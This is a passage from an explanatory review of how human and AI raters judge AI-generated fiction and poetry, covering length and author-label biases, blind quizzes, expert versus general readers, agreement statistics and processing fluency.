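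This doesn't show that two-thirds of the original advantage was bias. A longer memo may cover more exceptions, which would give a lawyer good reason to prefer it, and the new versions may have differed from the old ones in more than length. The size of the length difference seemed to matter little in the original choices. The higher-level output, almost always the longer one, won 64.0% of the time when the difference was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. The lawyers may have noticed which text was longer without caring much how much longer it was.

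The experiment is good evidence for comparing outputs rather than scoring them with rubrics. The same pool of lawyers judged the same tasks both ways, and comparisons recovered more of the intended difference in less time. This fits Thurstone's idea that people are better at telling two things apart than at placing one on a scale. But a format that is sensitive to small differences is also sensitive to irrelevant ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons may be quick partly because raters rely on shortcuts such as length. They reversed the lengths only for comparisons, so it isn't clear how much of the advantage over rubrics would remain if length were balanced. Their model estimates that excellent outputs would then win 57% of comparisons, which is not far above the 54.2% for rubrics on the original outputs, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs.

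A rubric can also record why one memo lost to another, which a vote doesn't. If the memo lost two points for an invented fact, a colleague can dispute the deduction and a developer can look for the cause. Yang and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by having raters use the criteria to guide their choice. Something similar might work for fiction, where criteria fixed in advance would tend to favour the kind of story their author had in mind. A reader could consider originality, dialogue and structure in turn and still choose the story that breaks the rules well.

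### Hiding the author

Evaluators also have to decide how to present the outputs. Arena's voters favoured the answer on the left, and the usual remedy is to assign sides at random so that both competitors benefit equally from being there. Authors' names are harder to balance because a name normally stays with its text, so evaluators hide them.

Showing raters the authors' names can change their choices a good deal. *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) tested this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells one story in 99 styles. The study took 30 of these versions from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite a plain version of the story in the same 30 styles. Then 556 people compared five pairs of passages each and chose the passage that better matched a given style, such as Cockney. A third of them saw no authors'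 names, a third saw the correct names, and a third saw the names swapped. Thirteen language models made the same comparisons.

| Names shown | People who chose GPT-4's passage | LLM judges that chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the names shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points, an odds ratio of 1.75. That equals 97 points on Arena's scale, far more than the gap between its top two models. The LLM judges' choices shifted by 34.3 percentage points, so hiding the author is even more important when a model does the judging. Part of the effect on people may come from prestige, since the label for the human passage named Queneau and his translator. Haverals and Martin tried other labels, but only with the LLM judges.

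The largest set of experiments on labels found a smaller effect. Between March 2023 and June 2024, Justin Berg of the University of Michigan and two colleagues ran 16 experiments in which about 27,000 people read creative writing by ChatGPT. Telling readers that AI was involved lowered their ratings by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes how the researchers varied the point of view, compared poetry with prose, and replaced human characters with aliens, animals and robots. They also tried presenting the AI as more human and the writing as a collaboration. Nothing reliably reduced the penalty. Their first report, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, had found a penalty for emotional first-person poems but no meaningful effect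 for short stories, so it took many more participants to show that the effect was general.

A more recent experiment is weak evidence against a penalty for AI authorship. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, showed 300 people a story of about 200 words by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a line naming a human author, a line naming Claude, or no author line. After excluding people who couldn't remember the author or failed a question about the story, they had 254 participants and found that the author line had no reliable effect on ratings of creativity, enjoyment, originality or willingness to recommend the story. The average rating was 4.72 out of 7 with the human name and 4.52 with Claude's, about 4% lower. That difference is close to the Michigan figure, and the experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size. The stories with no author line scored lowest, at 4.37, which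 is hard to explain if readers were only reacting against AI.

The label had a much clearer effect on how much work readers imagined had gone into the story. They guessed that the human author had spent about 148 minutes on it and that Claude had spent about 6. People who imagined more work also enjoyed the story more, even among those who knew that Claude had written it. This is only a correlation, and readers may have assumed that a story they liked took longer to write. People with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story when it carried Claude's name, but the label made no such difference among people who felt positively about AI. Such splits may explain why *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) found that revealing AI help often made readers rate the same text lower and disagree more about it.

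A text and its authorship label can affect ratings in opposite ways. MITSMR Middle East describes a study in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making* in which 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told each reader who had written the story, sometimes falsely. Readers often rated ChatGPT's stories higher but placed more value on human authorship. *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that they also struggled to tell which stories ChatGPT had written. If every label had been true, the study would have mixed the effect of the text with the effect of the label.

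The measured penalty for an AI label may depend on what readers are asked to do. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story labeled as written by a human or by AI, asked for their opinion, and then asked how much they would pay or work to finish reading it. A summary of the research, *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories*, reports that readers judged the story more harshly under the AI label but spent as much money and reading time on it. Perhaps the ratings partly expressed a view about AI, which cost nothing to express, while the spending reflected whether people wanted to know how the story ended.

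### Guessing the author in a blind test

Readers can still guess who wrote a passage when the names are hidden. The journalist Max Read argues in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* that many blind preference tests actually test whether readers can identify the author. People want to prefer human writing, so they choose the passage they think a human wrote. They often guess wrong because they take smoothness as a sign of a human author, as experiments with poetry suggest. On this account, a vote for the AI passage records a mistaken guess about its author, and preferences will change as people learn new signs of machine writing.

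The argument fits the Times quiz, where everyone could see from the title that one passage in each pair came from AI. It fits Haverals and Martin's experiment less well, because the people who saw no names also saw no mention of AI in the instructions, and they still chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time. Some may have suspected a machine anyway, but guesses about authorship are unlikely to account for the whole result. An evaluator who wants raters to judge the text should therefore hide the names and avoid telling raters that the test is about AI.

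Some critics object to hiding authors' names from raters. A commenter on Read's essay recalls that in the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave Cambridge students poems without their authors' names, and the students consistently preferred the mediocre ones and dismissed the difficult ones as incoherent. In the commenter's view, removing the names made real judgment impossible. Knowing that a poem is by a serious poet can persuade a reader to try a difficult line again, but it would also lead readers to excuse bad lines. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, readers trusted false labels as readily as true ones. Blind tests are the right choice for comparing two texts, but they don't predict what people will choose to read when they know who wrote it.

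### A paragraph or a whole book

More than 86,000 people took the Times quiz, and 54% preferred the AI passages, according to SmarterX. Results for individual pairs were less one-sided and changed as votes came in. The post *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* recorded the following splits.

| Author of the human passage | Chose the human passage | Chose Claude's |
|---|---|---|
| Cormac McCarthy | 50% | 50% |
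| Ursula K. Le Guin | 51% | 49% |
| Carl Sagan | 35% | 65% |
| Hilary Mantel | 56% | 44% |
| Elizabeth Bishop | 52% | 48% |

Claude's average share here is 51%. The 54% may come from a later count, or it may be the share of readers who picked Claude's passages most of the time, not the share of individual choices. Either way, Claude's lead came from the pair with Sagan, the only science writer of the five. Without that pair, the human passages win 52% of the votes. A result that depends so heavily on one pair is weak evidence about AI and human writing in general, and having 86,000 voters doesn't make up for having only five pairs.

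The choice of passages raises other problems. In *AI or Humans?*, mleddy (2026) points out that Claude selected the human passages as well as writing its own, that not all the human passages are especially good, and that readers of modern American poetry would probably recognise one at once. The test was not blind for those readers. The paired passages also had different subjects, so some people might have chosen the subject they preferred rather than the better writing. In Bishop's passage, the speaker catches a battered old fish, while in Claude's, two people find an owl and bury it. McCarthy's passage, in which the judge talks about war, was paired with one by Claude in which a grandfather explains why a church has no roof.

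The most common objection to judging single paragraphs is that nobody reads that way. The writer Ben Mauk says he doesn't go to a bookstore to buy a paragraph of Han Kang or Cormac McCarthy, and that the relevant question is whether he would prefer a whole book by an AI McCarthy. He suspects that clarity and simple rhetorical devices, such as repeated sentence openings, matter more in a stray paragraph than in one read as part of a longer work. A paragraph also can't show whether a writer can keep track of several characters, prepare a twist or give people consistent motives. Mauk chose the human passage four times out of five and doubted that he had learned anything about his taste in narrative. FlowingData's *AI or human writing passages* (2026) adds that longer pieces would probably favour human writers, at least for now.

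One reasonable defense of short samples is that they isolate style. A reader comparing two paragraphs can't be swayed by the plot or pacing of a whole story, so the choice depends on the sentences. The LessWrong post also defends short samples on practical grounds. Passages of under 200 words take little effort to produce and judge, and its author doesn't expect models to write well at length until they can write well briefly. The post also shows how much a careful reader can find in a short passage. Le Guin's passage ends with the line "To light a candle is to cast a shadow", which gives a physical example of an act that brings its own drawback. In Claude's version, a cured fever "will rise again somewhere", and the post objects that this isn't a drawback of the cure.

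Yet 49% of quiz-takers preferred Claude's passage in that pair, and close reading doesn't always favour the human author. One commenter on the post argued that Claude's answer to Mantel, a paragraph about letters with several meanings, is really good because it has several meanings itself. Short samples allow this kind of argument because both sides can point to the words. The Times quiz isolated style poorly because the passages in each pair differed in subject. Haverals and Martin's design isolates it better because Queneau and GPT-4 told the same story.

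Mark Lawrence, a fantasy novelist, avoided the problem of judging an isolated paragraph by using complete stories. In August 2025, he posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog, all on the theme of a demon (Lawrence, 2025, *So ... is AI writing any good?*). AI wrote four, Lawrence wrote one, and the novelists Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron wrote the others. Readers rated each story and guessed whether a person had written it. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, the voters as a group were right about the origin of three stories, wrong about three and undecided on two. An AI story received the highest rating, and the AI stories had a higher average rating than the human ones. In a similar test that Lawrence ran in 2023, the human authors did better overall.

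This result is harder to dismiss than the quiz, because the readers judged finished pieces by successful authors, but it still has weaknesses. According to a quotation in Azath Vitr (2025), in *Algorithms and automation*, Lawrence's post drew 964 votes on the origin of the first story but only 474 ratings of the eighth, so the later scores came from a smaller and presumably more patient group. The order of the stories also mattered. Hobb's came last, and its twist was that a girl had summoned a demon. Thing of Things' *AIs can beat human fiction writers* says that the twist fell flat because anyone who had read seven demon stories was already expecting the demon. Randomizing the order for each reader would have spread that disadvantage across all eight stories. In the 2023 test, readers could see the star ratings as they accumulated, and Lawrence (2023) thought that a run of low scores might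 have led later voters to rate a story lower still.

Lawrence pointed out that the human authors were novelists working in a form that wasn't their strongest, and that AI is most likely to succeed at short pieces. In his post on the results, Lawrence (2025) explained that he couldn't have persuaded enough people to read eight 20,000-word novellas, or busy authors to write them. He was sure that the humans would have won such a contest outright and thought that it would have taught him little, but it would have tested what Mauk asks about. At 250 words a minute, one reader would need more than ten hours to finish eight novellas, compared with about eleven minutes for the stories on the blog. Most experiments on AI fiction have used texts of 450 words or fewer. They can show which sentences, images and small plots readers prefer, but not whether the same readers would still prefer the same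 writer after two hundred pages.

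## Who the raters are

Two groups of readers can choose opposite winners when they compare the same passages and answer the same question, as trained and general readers did in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. Computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty, copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon of the University of Michigan ran the study to find out whether AI imitations of well-known authors could compete with human writing, a question that matters in copyright lawsuits.

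### One set of passages, two kinds of reader

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from American master's programmes in creative writing, and paid them $75 per passage to imitate these authors. For each passage, a writer received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a summary of a passage the author had written. The writer then wrote a new version of up to 450 words, with no time limit. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 passages. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. All three models date from 2024, and their developers have since released several newer generations.

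The researchers paired each human passage with an AI passage that had the same content, and readers did not know the source of either. Readers judging quality chose the better-written passage. Readers judging style also saw the author's original and chose the closer imitation. Three of the 28 writers and 19 of the 516 general readers judged each pair, and no writer judged a pair containing their own work. The general readers were college graduates born in the United States or Britain. Everyone had to explain each choice in two or three sentences, and the researchers excluded people who rushed or had AI write their explanations.

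A second round tested models trained on the authors' work. The researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o summarise each one. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into passages, leaving out the passage that the human writers had imitated. Each trained copy wrote one passage, which was compared with all three human versions. The two rounds produced 10,920 judgments, half on quality and half on style. The table gives the results for quality.

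| AI passages by | Readers | Odds ratio for AI | AI win rate | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | Expert | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| Ordinary models | General | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Models trained on the author | Expert | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Models trained on the author | General | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

The odds ratios make the votes look more lopsided than they were. Each ratio is the AI passages' odds of winning divided by the human passages' odds. If the AI wins 57.8% of votes, its odds are 1.37 and the human odds are 0.73, which gives a ratio of 1.87. Because every win for one side is a loss for the other, the ratio is the square of the AI's odds. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon describe the experts' preference for human passages in the first round as six- to eight-fold, but the votes on quality split 73 to 27, less than three to one.

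The experts' choices in the first round also depended on the model. They chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet's passages 43% of the time, which is not reliably different from an even split, but chose GPT-4o's and Gemini's only 19% of the time. General readers chose GPT-4o's most often, at 62%. Training the models on the authors' books made both groups more likely to choose the AI passages, with a larger shift among the experts. On style, experts then chose the trained models' passages 74% of the time, and general readers chose them 80% of the time.

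One set of passages imitates Tony Tulathimutte, whose character Kant emails everyone he knows to say that he is gay, expects disaster and gets heart emojis. GPT-4o, given only instructions, compared Kant's draft subject lines to "tarot cards predicting his fate" and the weeks that followed to "an overcooked spaghetti noodle". All three expert readers preferred the plainer human version, and each image drew complaints from two of them. The copy of GPT-4o trained on Tulathimutte's books wrote that the replies amounted to "a turbocharged Like button". All three expert readers who compared that version with the same human passage preferred the AI's.

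The second round gave the AI models advantages over the human writers. The models were trained on an author's complete works, while the human writers had 20 excerpts. The researchers also regenerated AI passages that left out required content or copied the original, and had GPT-4o correct awkward or illogical sentences. The result concerns short imitations, and each author's result depends on a single AI passage. These problems matter less for comparing the two groups of readers, because both judged the same texts.

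### The reasons readers gave

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed readers' explanations and interviewed the writers. This follow-up uses the same design and the same 28 experts, with agreement figures that match the first paper's, so it does not independently confirm the experts' verdicts. It has a smaller group of 131 general readers, with five judging each pair, and decides each pair by majority vote. In the first round, the human passage won 82.7% of pairs among experts and 44.0% among general readers. After training, the models won 62.2% of pairs among experts and 68.9% among general readers. That gap between the groups was too small to be reliable with 90 pairs, but the larger study, with 516 general readers, did find one.

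General readers most often praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. One complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, whose long sentences are part of his style. When general readers mentioned emotion, they tended to call a passage moving without saying how it moved them. The experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79 for general readers, and more often quoted particular lines. They discussed the narrator's point of view, imagery and whether a passage explained too much.

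Readers who value clarity don't always prefer AI writing. One general reader, comparing the human version of Kant's email with the trained model's, had to reread the AI passage and preferred the human one because it was simpler. This reader called the human passage "effective, fluent and coherent", which closely matches the wording of the question. The instructions told all raters to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, and defined fluency as natural and smooth writing. General readers may have rewarded smoothness partly because the researchers had asked them to. The experts read the same instructions, but probably had firmer ideas about what good writing involves.

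### How much raters agree

Kappa measures how often raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If $P_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

If raters choose between two options and have no overall lean towards either, two of them would agree on 50% of pairs by chance. A kappa of 0.41 then means that two expert readers would agree on about 70% of pairs, and a kappa of 0.08 means that two general readers would agree on 54%. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon used Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters.

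The experts' kappa rose to 0.67 in the second round, although their overall votes were closer to an even split. They agreed on which pairs the AI won and which it lost. A shared habit of voting for human-sounding text could not produce this pattern by itself.

Low agreement between individuals doesn't make a large group's average useless. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how closely the average of $k$ raters would match the average of another such group:

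$$R = \frac{k\kappa}{1 + (k-1)\kappa}$$

If kappa is taken as the reliability of one rater, the three experts on each first-round pair have a combined reliability of 0.68, and the 19 general readers have 0.62. Reaching 0.8 would take about 6 experts or 46 general readers. The general readers are therefore almost as reliable as the experts when combined, but the two groups still gave different answers.

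Kappa also depends on the texts. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), three annotators compared 44 pairs of AI stories. Their agreement on which story they would rather read was 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar scale. The annotators were the paper's first author and two students from outside the project, one without a technical background. Three people is a tiny sample, but the result suggests that raters without literary training can agree well when the difference between two stories is clear enough. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers preferred human translations to machine ones. Because close calls lower agreement among any raters, the paper also reports agreement separately for passages where both readers thought one version significantly better.

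### Inferring readers' tastes from texts

*The Reader is the Metric*, by Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, combined five existing datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, to try to explain why some studies find that readers prefer AI stories and others find the reverse. Four of the datasets are in the table. In the fifth, ten online workers rated 1,056 stories, most of them by language models of about GPT-2's generation. The newest models in the five datasets, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, date from 2023.

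| Stories compared | Readers | Preferred AI |
|---|---|---|
| Short film synopses from public databases, and by a small model, BART-large | 68 business students | 58% |
| Comic fight stories by 5 people and 12 models | 10 creative writing students | 23% |
| Film synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron, and by GPT-4 | 6 literary experts | 13% |
| *New Yorker* stories, and stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 7 critics and writers | 2% |

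Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of each story with software. Some described the prose, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and the years of schooling a reader would need. Others described the story's themes, the range of rhetorical devices, how much the mood varied and how predictable the text was to a language model. The basic idea is that a reader $j$ adds up the features of a story $x$, giving each feature $f$ a personal weight:

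$$U_j(x) = \sum_f w_{jf}\, x_f$$

Nobody can observe the weights, so Marco and colleagues estimated them from each reader's scores. They added up the scores a reader had given each story, then calculated how the features differed between every two stories the reader had scored differently. For each reader, they used these differences to train a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict which story the reader had scored higher. They chose random forests because a simple weighted sum predicted choices less well. They then measured how much each feature had contributed to each forest's predictions, which gave every reader a list of 17 importance values. A clustering program sorted these lists into two groups without information about who the readers were.

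Most of the general readers fell into a group that Marco and colleagues call surface-focused, and most of the literary experts into a group they call holistic. The creative writing students were split between the two. Sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading best predicted the surface-focused readers' scores, and these readers tended to favour elaborate sentences that were still easy to read. Themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and changes of mood mattered more for the holistic readers, who tended to favour stories with less cheerful and more varied moods.

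These profiles may partly reflect differences between the datasets. The experts mostly compared professional fiction with chatbot output, while the business students compared synopses from film databases with the output of a small model trained for the task. The importance of a feature depends on how much it varies among the stories a person reads. If every story in a dataset is equally easy to read, readability can't predict anyone's choices, however much the readers care about it. But the creative writing students were divided even though their stories all came from one prompt, which suggests that readers differed as well. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon provide stronger evidence that the kind of reader matters, because their two groups read the same passages.

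### Do expert readers measure quality?

The expert readers in these studies were not neutral judges, so their ratings can't be assumed to measure quality while other readers' ratings record only what they like. The experts had also written the human passages, so in the first round they were choosing between passages by AI models and passages by their own colleagues. They did not judge their own work, which removes the most direct conflict of interest, but someone who has just written a restrained imitation of Annie Ernaux may favour restraint in someone else's.

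The experts also had similar training in writing programmes. All lived in the United States and were between 25 and 35 years old. One told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that such programmes push students to write in a specific and rather odd way, and that many students arrive having read the same books. Another thought the programmes and AI both push writing towards uniformity. Some experts' explanations apply "show, don't tell", an old slogan of American writing courses, almost word for word. They criticised AI passages for stating feelings that the human versions left readers to infer. People who learned the same rule will agree about which passages break it, even if the rule is a bad one.

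The experts may also have marked down passages they recognised as AI writing. They knew that AI researchers were running the study, and one said afterwards that "you want to always be picking the person". Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon looked for such a penalty with Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 97% of the ordinary models' passages, 3% of the trained models' and none of the human ones. Expert readers' odds of choosing a passage were about 7.5 times lower at the top of Pangram's scale than at the bottom. This adds little separate evidence of a penalty, because in the first round the score was almost always near 1 for AI passages and near 0 for human ones. The factor therefore mostly repeats the odds ratio of 0.13, which is about 1 divided by 7.5.

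Two other results are better evidence that the experts were judging more than whether a passage sounded like AI. In the first round, Pangram must have flagged at least 45 of Claude's 50 passages, yet Claude won 43% of the experts' votes while the other models won 19%. Recognition alone is unlikely to explain that gap unless Claude's passages were much harder for people to recognise than for software. In the second round, when the experts presumably rarely recognised AI text, they still had a preference, choosing the AI 58% of the time, with a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 64%. Some penalty for recognisable AI text is still likely. A better test would ask readers to guess the author after each vote and check whether they marked down human passages that they mistook for AI.

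The best reason to trust the experts is that their verdict changed when the text changed. If they had preferred human writing out of loyalty or habit, the trained models should have kept losing, at least whenever the experts suspected AI. The experts also praised particular lines, and different experts often picked the same line for the same reason. Their judgments clearly follow something in the writing, as Hume hoped the judgments of competent critics would. It is harder to say whether they follow quality in general or quality as American writing programmes understand it. A panel of translators or novelists without such degrees would help answer that.

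Experts can also take the shortcuts associated with general readers. One writer said in an interview that they had looked "primarily for just readability", perhaps choosing the easier passage over the more original one. The interviews can't show how common this was. The 15 pairs that each of the 21 interviewees discussed were all chosen because an AI passage had won, which gave the interviewees a reason to doubt their earlier judgments. The danger extends beyond fiction, since the most senior lawyers in JudgmentBench agreed least with the intended order of quality.

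General readers' ratings also reflect more than liking. The readers were asked about writing quality, and clarity is part of quality in most kinds of writing. A reader who finds a passage confusing may have missed something, or may have noticed that it is badly written. A better criticism is that a vote for the clearer passage doesn't account for what the other passage's difficulty was meant to achieve.

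### When disagreement is not error

Marco and colleagues take what they call a perspectivist view. They hold that what counts as good writing depends on the reader, so differences between readers are information about their tastes, not noise around one correct answer. The experts and the general readers who judged GPT-4o's passages valued different things, so on this view it makes no sense to ask which group was right, and an evaluator should report both results.

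This approach avoids a misleading average. If equal numbers of experts and general readers had voted in the first round, the AI's overall win rate would have been about 42%, which describes neither group. Pooling the groups' votes can also favor a text that few readers love, like the bland model's in the voting example.

It is hard to decide which readers form a group. Marco and colleagues cite Yuri Bizzoni and colleagues, who propose pooling judgments within professional or social groups and argue that each such group judges consistently. The expert readers fit that description fairly well. But the 516 college graduates, whose agreement was 0.08, hardly share a taste, and their 57% preference for AI could combine several groups with opposite preferences, perhaps some who love dense prose and others who can't stand it.

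Low agreement could also mean that many general readers were choosing almost at random. Evaluators can tell these explanations apart by showing people the same pair again some weeks later. Readers with settled tastes will mostly repeat their choices, even if they disagree with one another, while careless readers will be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found, using near-repeats in PRISM, that such inconsistency can be common. Neither of Chakrabarty's studies reports a repeat test, so nobody knows how much of the general readers' disagreement comes from taste.

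Perspectivism also works better for some judgments than for others. Two readers can reasonably disagree about whether a sad ending is better than a hopeful one. But if one of them overlooks an invented fact in a summary, or misses that the narrator of a story is lying, their disagreement is at least partly due to a mistake. An evaluator can check for such mistakes by asking raters a few questions about the text.

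### Choosing raters for a purpose

The right raters depend on what the evaluator wants to know. A publisher asking which of two romance novels will sell should ask people who buy romance novels rather than literary critics. A company building a writing assistant for novelists should ask novelists. A literary magazine choosing between submissions could reasonably rely on its editors, because its readers have chosen to trust their taste. Choosing raters is hardest for a developer who wants a model to write better in general, because "better" is undefined until someone specifies which readers the writing is for.

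Some projects need several kinds of rater. To evaluate a story, for example, a project might ask general readers whether they wanted to keep reading and editors whether the structure worked. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-language models, assigned raters by criterion. A general crowd checked outputs for excessive repetition and judged how natural the language sounded. Panels in fields such as literature, law and science scored qualities that required knowledge of the task. Prospective raters took an exam, and a supervisor reviewed their comments when their scores differed from a reference answer.

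Evaluators should also describe their raters precisely, because labels such as "expert" cover very different people. *RAVEL* (2026) hired 36 "experts in writing" who needed at least a bachelor's degree, and seven of them came from engineering fields. All of Chakrabarty's general readers would have met that education requirement. The label "general readers" can mislead too, since his came from two countries and all had degrees and perfect approval records on a site for paid studies. They may read few novels, and the study provides little evidence about teenagers or people reading in a second language.

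Mixing groups of raters is reasonable if the evaluator can separate them later. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) recruited professors, students and people outside universities to capture the general public's view of creativity. It also recorded each rater's education and experience with AI, which makes it possible to check whether the average hides disagreement between groups.

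The number of raters in each group also matters, because the largest group has the most influence on a pooled result. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon report that the trained models beat the human writers on quality for 28 of 30 authors. Each author's result pools 72 votes, 63 of them from general readers. The pooled result is useful to a publisher thinking about sales to college graduates. An editor at a literary magazine would care more about the other nine votes, but nine are too few to draw firm conclusions about any one author.

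## Why easy and emotionally familiar work wins votes

General readers often praise a passage because it flows well, but it can flow well because the writer is skilful or because its content is simple. Poetry is useful for studying the difference because many admired poems are hard to follow. In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh published two experiments comparing poems by ten famous poets with imitations by ChatGPT 3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot.

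### Famous poets against ChatGPT

The poets ranged from Chaucer and Shakespeare to Sylvia Plath and the living American poet Dorothea Lasky. Porter and Machery took five poems by each from an online database, all under 30 lines and none among the poet's ten most popular. They then asked ChatGPT for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five, regardless of quality.

In the first experiment, 1,634 people in the United States each read five poems by one poet and five imitations, and guessed whether a person or AI had written each poem. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The five poems least often judged to be human were all by human poets. When participants explained their guesses, they said that a poem "doesn't make sense", or something similar, 144 times about human poems and 29 times about AI poems. About 90% of participants read poetry a few times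 a year or less, but the more experienced readers didn't guess measurably better.

In the second experiment, another 696 people used seven-point scales to rate ten of the poems, five by humans and five by AI, on overall quality and 13 narrower qualities. Porter and Machery told some of them that famous poets had written all the poems, told others that AI had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote them.

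| Comparison | Difference in points | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| AI poems against human poems, overall quality | +1.05 | 0.67 |
| AI poems against human poems, rhythm | +1.17 | 0.85 |
| AI poems against human poems, originality | +0.06 | 0.04 |
| Readers told "AI" against readers told "human", overall quality | −0.81 | −0.51 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. If the ratings follow bell curves, a d of 0.67 means that a random rating of an AI poem would be higher than a random rating of a human poem about 68% of the time. The AI label lowered scores by nearly as much as the AI text raised them. If the two effects add, a correctly labeled AI poem would still have scored about a quarter of a point higher than a correctly labeled human poem.

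Ten poems is a small sample, however many people rate them, but all five AI poems scored higher for overall quality than all five human ones. The chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 252. The AI poems had a reliable advantage on every quality except originality, so people weren't simply giving their favourites higher marks for everything.

Porter and Machery offer one explanation for why readers preferred the AI poems and mistook them for human work. The AI poems have obvious subjects. The imitation of Plath is about sadness, and the imitation of Byron is about a beautiful, unhappy woman. One of the human poems, T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", compares a newspaper's readers to a field of corn and mentions a seventeenth-century French moralist. They argue that people who read little poetry enjoy the poems they can follow. Because these readers expect to like human work more,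 they take enjoyment as a sign that a person wrote the poem and difficulty as a sign that a machine produced nonsense.

The ratings fit this account, since people who thought a poem conveyed its image, mood and theme well were more likely to think a human wrote it. Once Porter and Machery accounted for such ratings, AI poems were no longer more likely than human poems to be judged human. But they did not measure how easy each poem was to follow. Their evidence that ease made people like the poems more is the "doesn't make sense" comments, which came from the guessing experiment, and the obvious difference between the two sets of poems.

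### Davis's objections

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, read the whole collection and replied the same month with *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024). He found hardly an original thought, metaphor or phrase in the fifty AI poems. An imitation of Allen Ginsberg calls art a beacon of hope that "helps us to cope and to cope". One imitation of Chaucer was the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*. Of the other 49 AI poems, 42 were in four-line stanzas, and nearly all had a regular beat and the simplest rhyme schemes. Even the imitations of Walt Whitman rhymed, though he is famous for unrhymed free verse.

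Davis also objected to the claim in Porter and Machery's title that AI poems are "indistinguishable" from human ones. His rule attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a series of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The rule classified about 88% of the AI poems and about 88% of the human poems correctly, and most of the human poems it got wrong were Shakespeare's own sonnets. Davis wrote the rule after reading the poems, which made it easier to fit them, but it also classified 85% of the 702 poems in a standard anthology as human. Someone who knew what to look for could therefore have easily told most of the poems apart. Porter and Machery's participants didn't know, and Davis expects that showing them five examples of each kind beforehand would have raised their scores a great deal.

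His point about the choice of poets matters more for preference ratings. Apart from perhaps Chaucer, he says, these poets weren't writing for a mass audience, and Longfellow, Kipling, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker might have done better against ChatGPT. Leaving out each poet's most popular poems probably made the human set even less appealing. The experiment therefore shows that readers preferred some easy poems by AI to some hard poems by people, not that general readers prefer AI poetry to human poetry. It also can't separate the effect of ease from other differences between the two sets.

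If Davis is right about how bad the AI poems are, the result is more worrying for evaluators, because readers rated the worse poems a full point higher. But that depends on his judgment, and he knew who had written each poem. He thinks it is close to an objective truth that the real Whitman poem he quotes is better than the imitation. He also thinks someone could devise measurable criteria to show this, though he did not do so. He agrees with Porter and Machery about why readers liked the AI poems, and he allows that preferring a cheerful, shallow poem may be perfectly reasonable.

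Tests of models newer than ChatGPT 3.5 have had more mixed results. GPT-4o's stories won 67% of votes against competition winners, while Claude's passages only roughly tied with the human ones in the New York Times quiz. In Chakrabarty's experiments, models trained on particular authors' books won over expert readers as well as general ones, which is hard to explain by simplicity alone. Newer models still seem to write conventional verse, though. In *Cultural Collapse*, Heuser analysed more than 15,000 AI poems and found that, judging by rhyme, models write more conservative verse than poets did even in the most traditional periods.

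### Why ease feels like quality

Processing fluency is the ease with which the mind takes something in. In 2004, Rolf Reber, Norbert Schwarz and Piotr Winkielman proposed that people like things more when they process them more easily, because easy processing is mildly pleasant and people attribute the pleasure to the thing itself rather than to the ease. Ortlieb and Carbon review the evidence, which comes mostly from pictures, in *Kitsch and Perception* (2018). People tend to prefer familiar symbols, average-looking faces and shapes with clear outlines.

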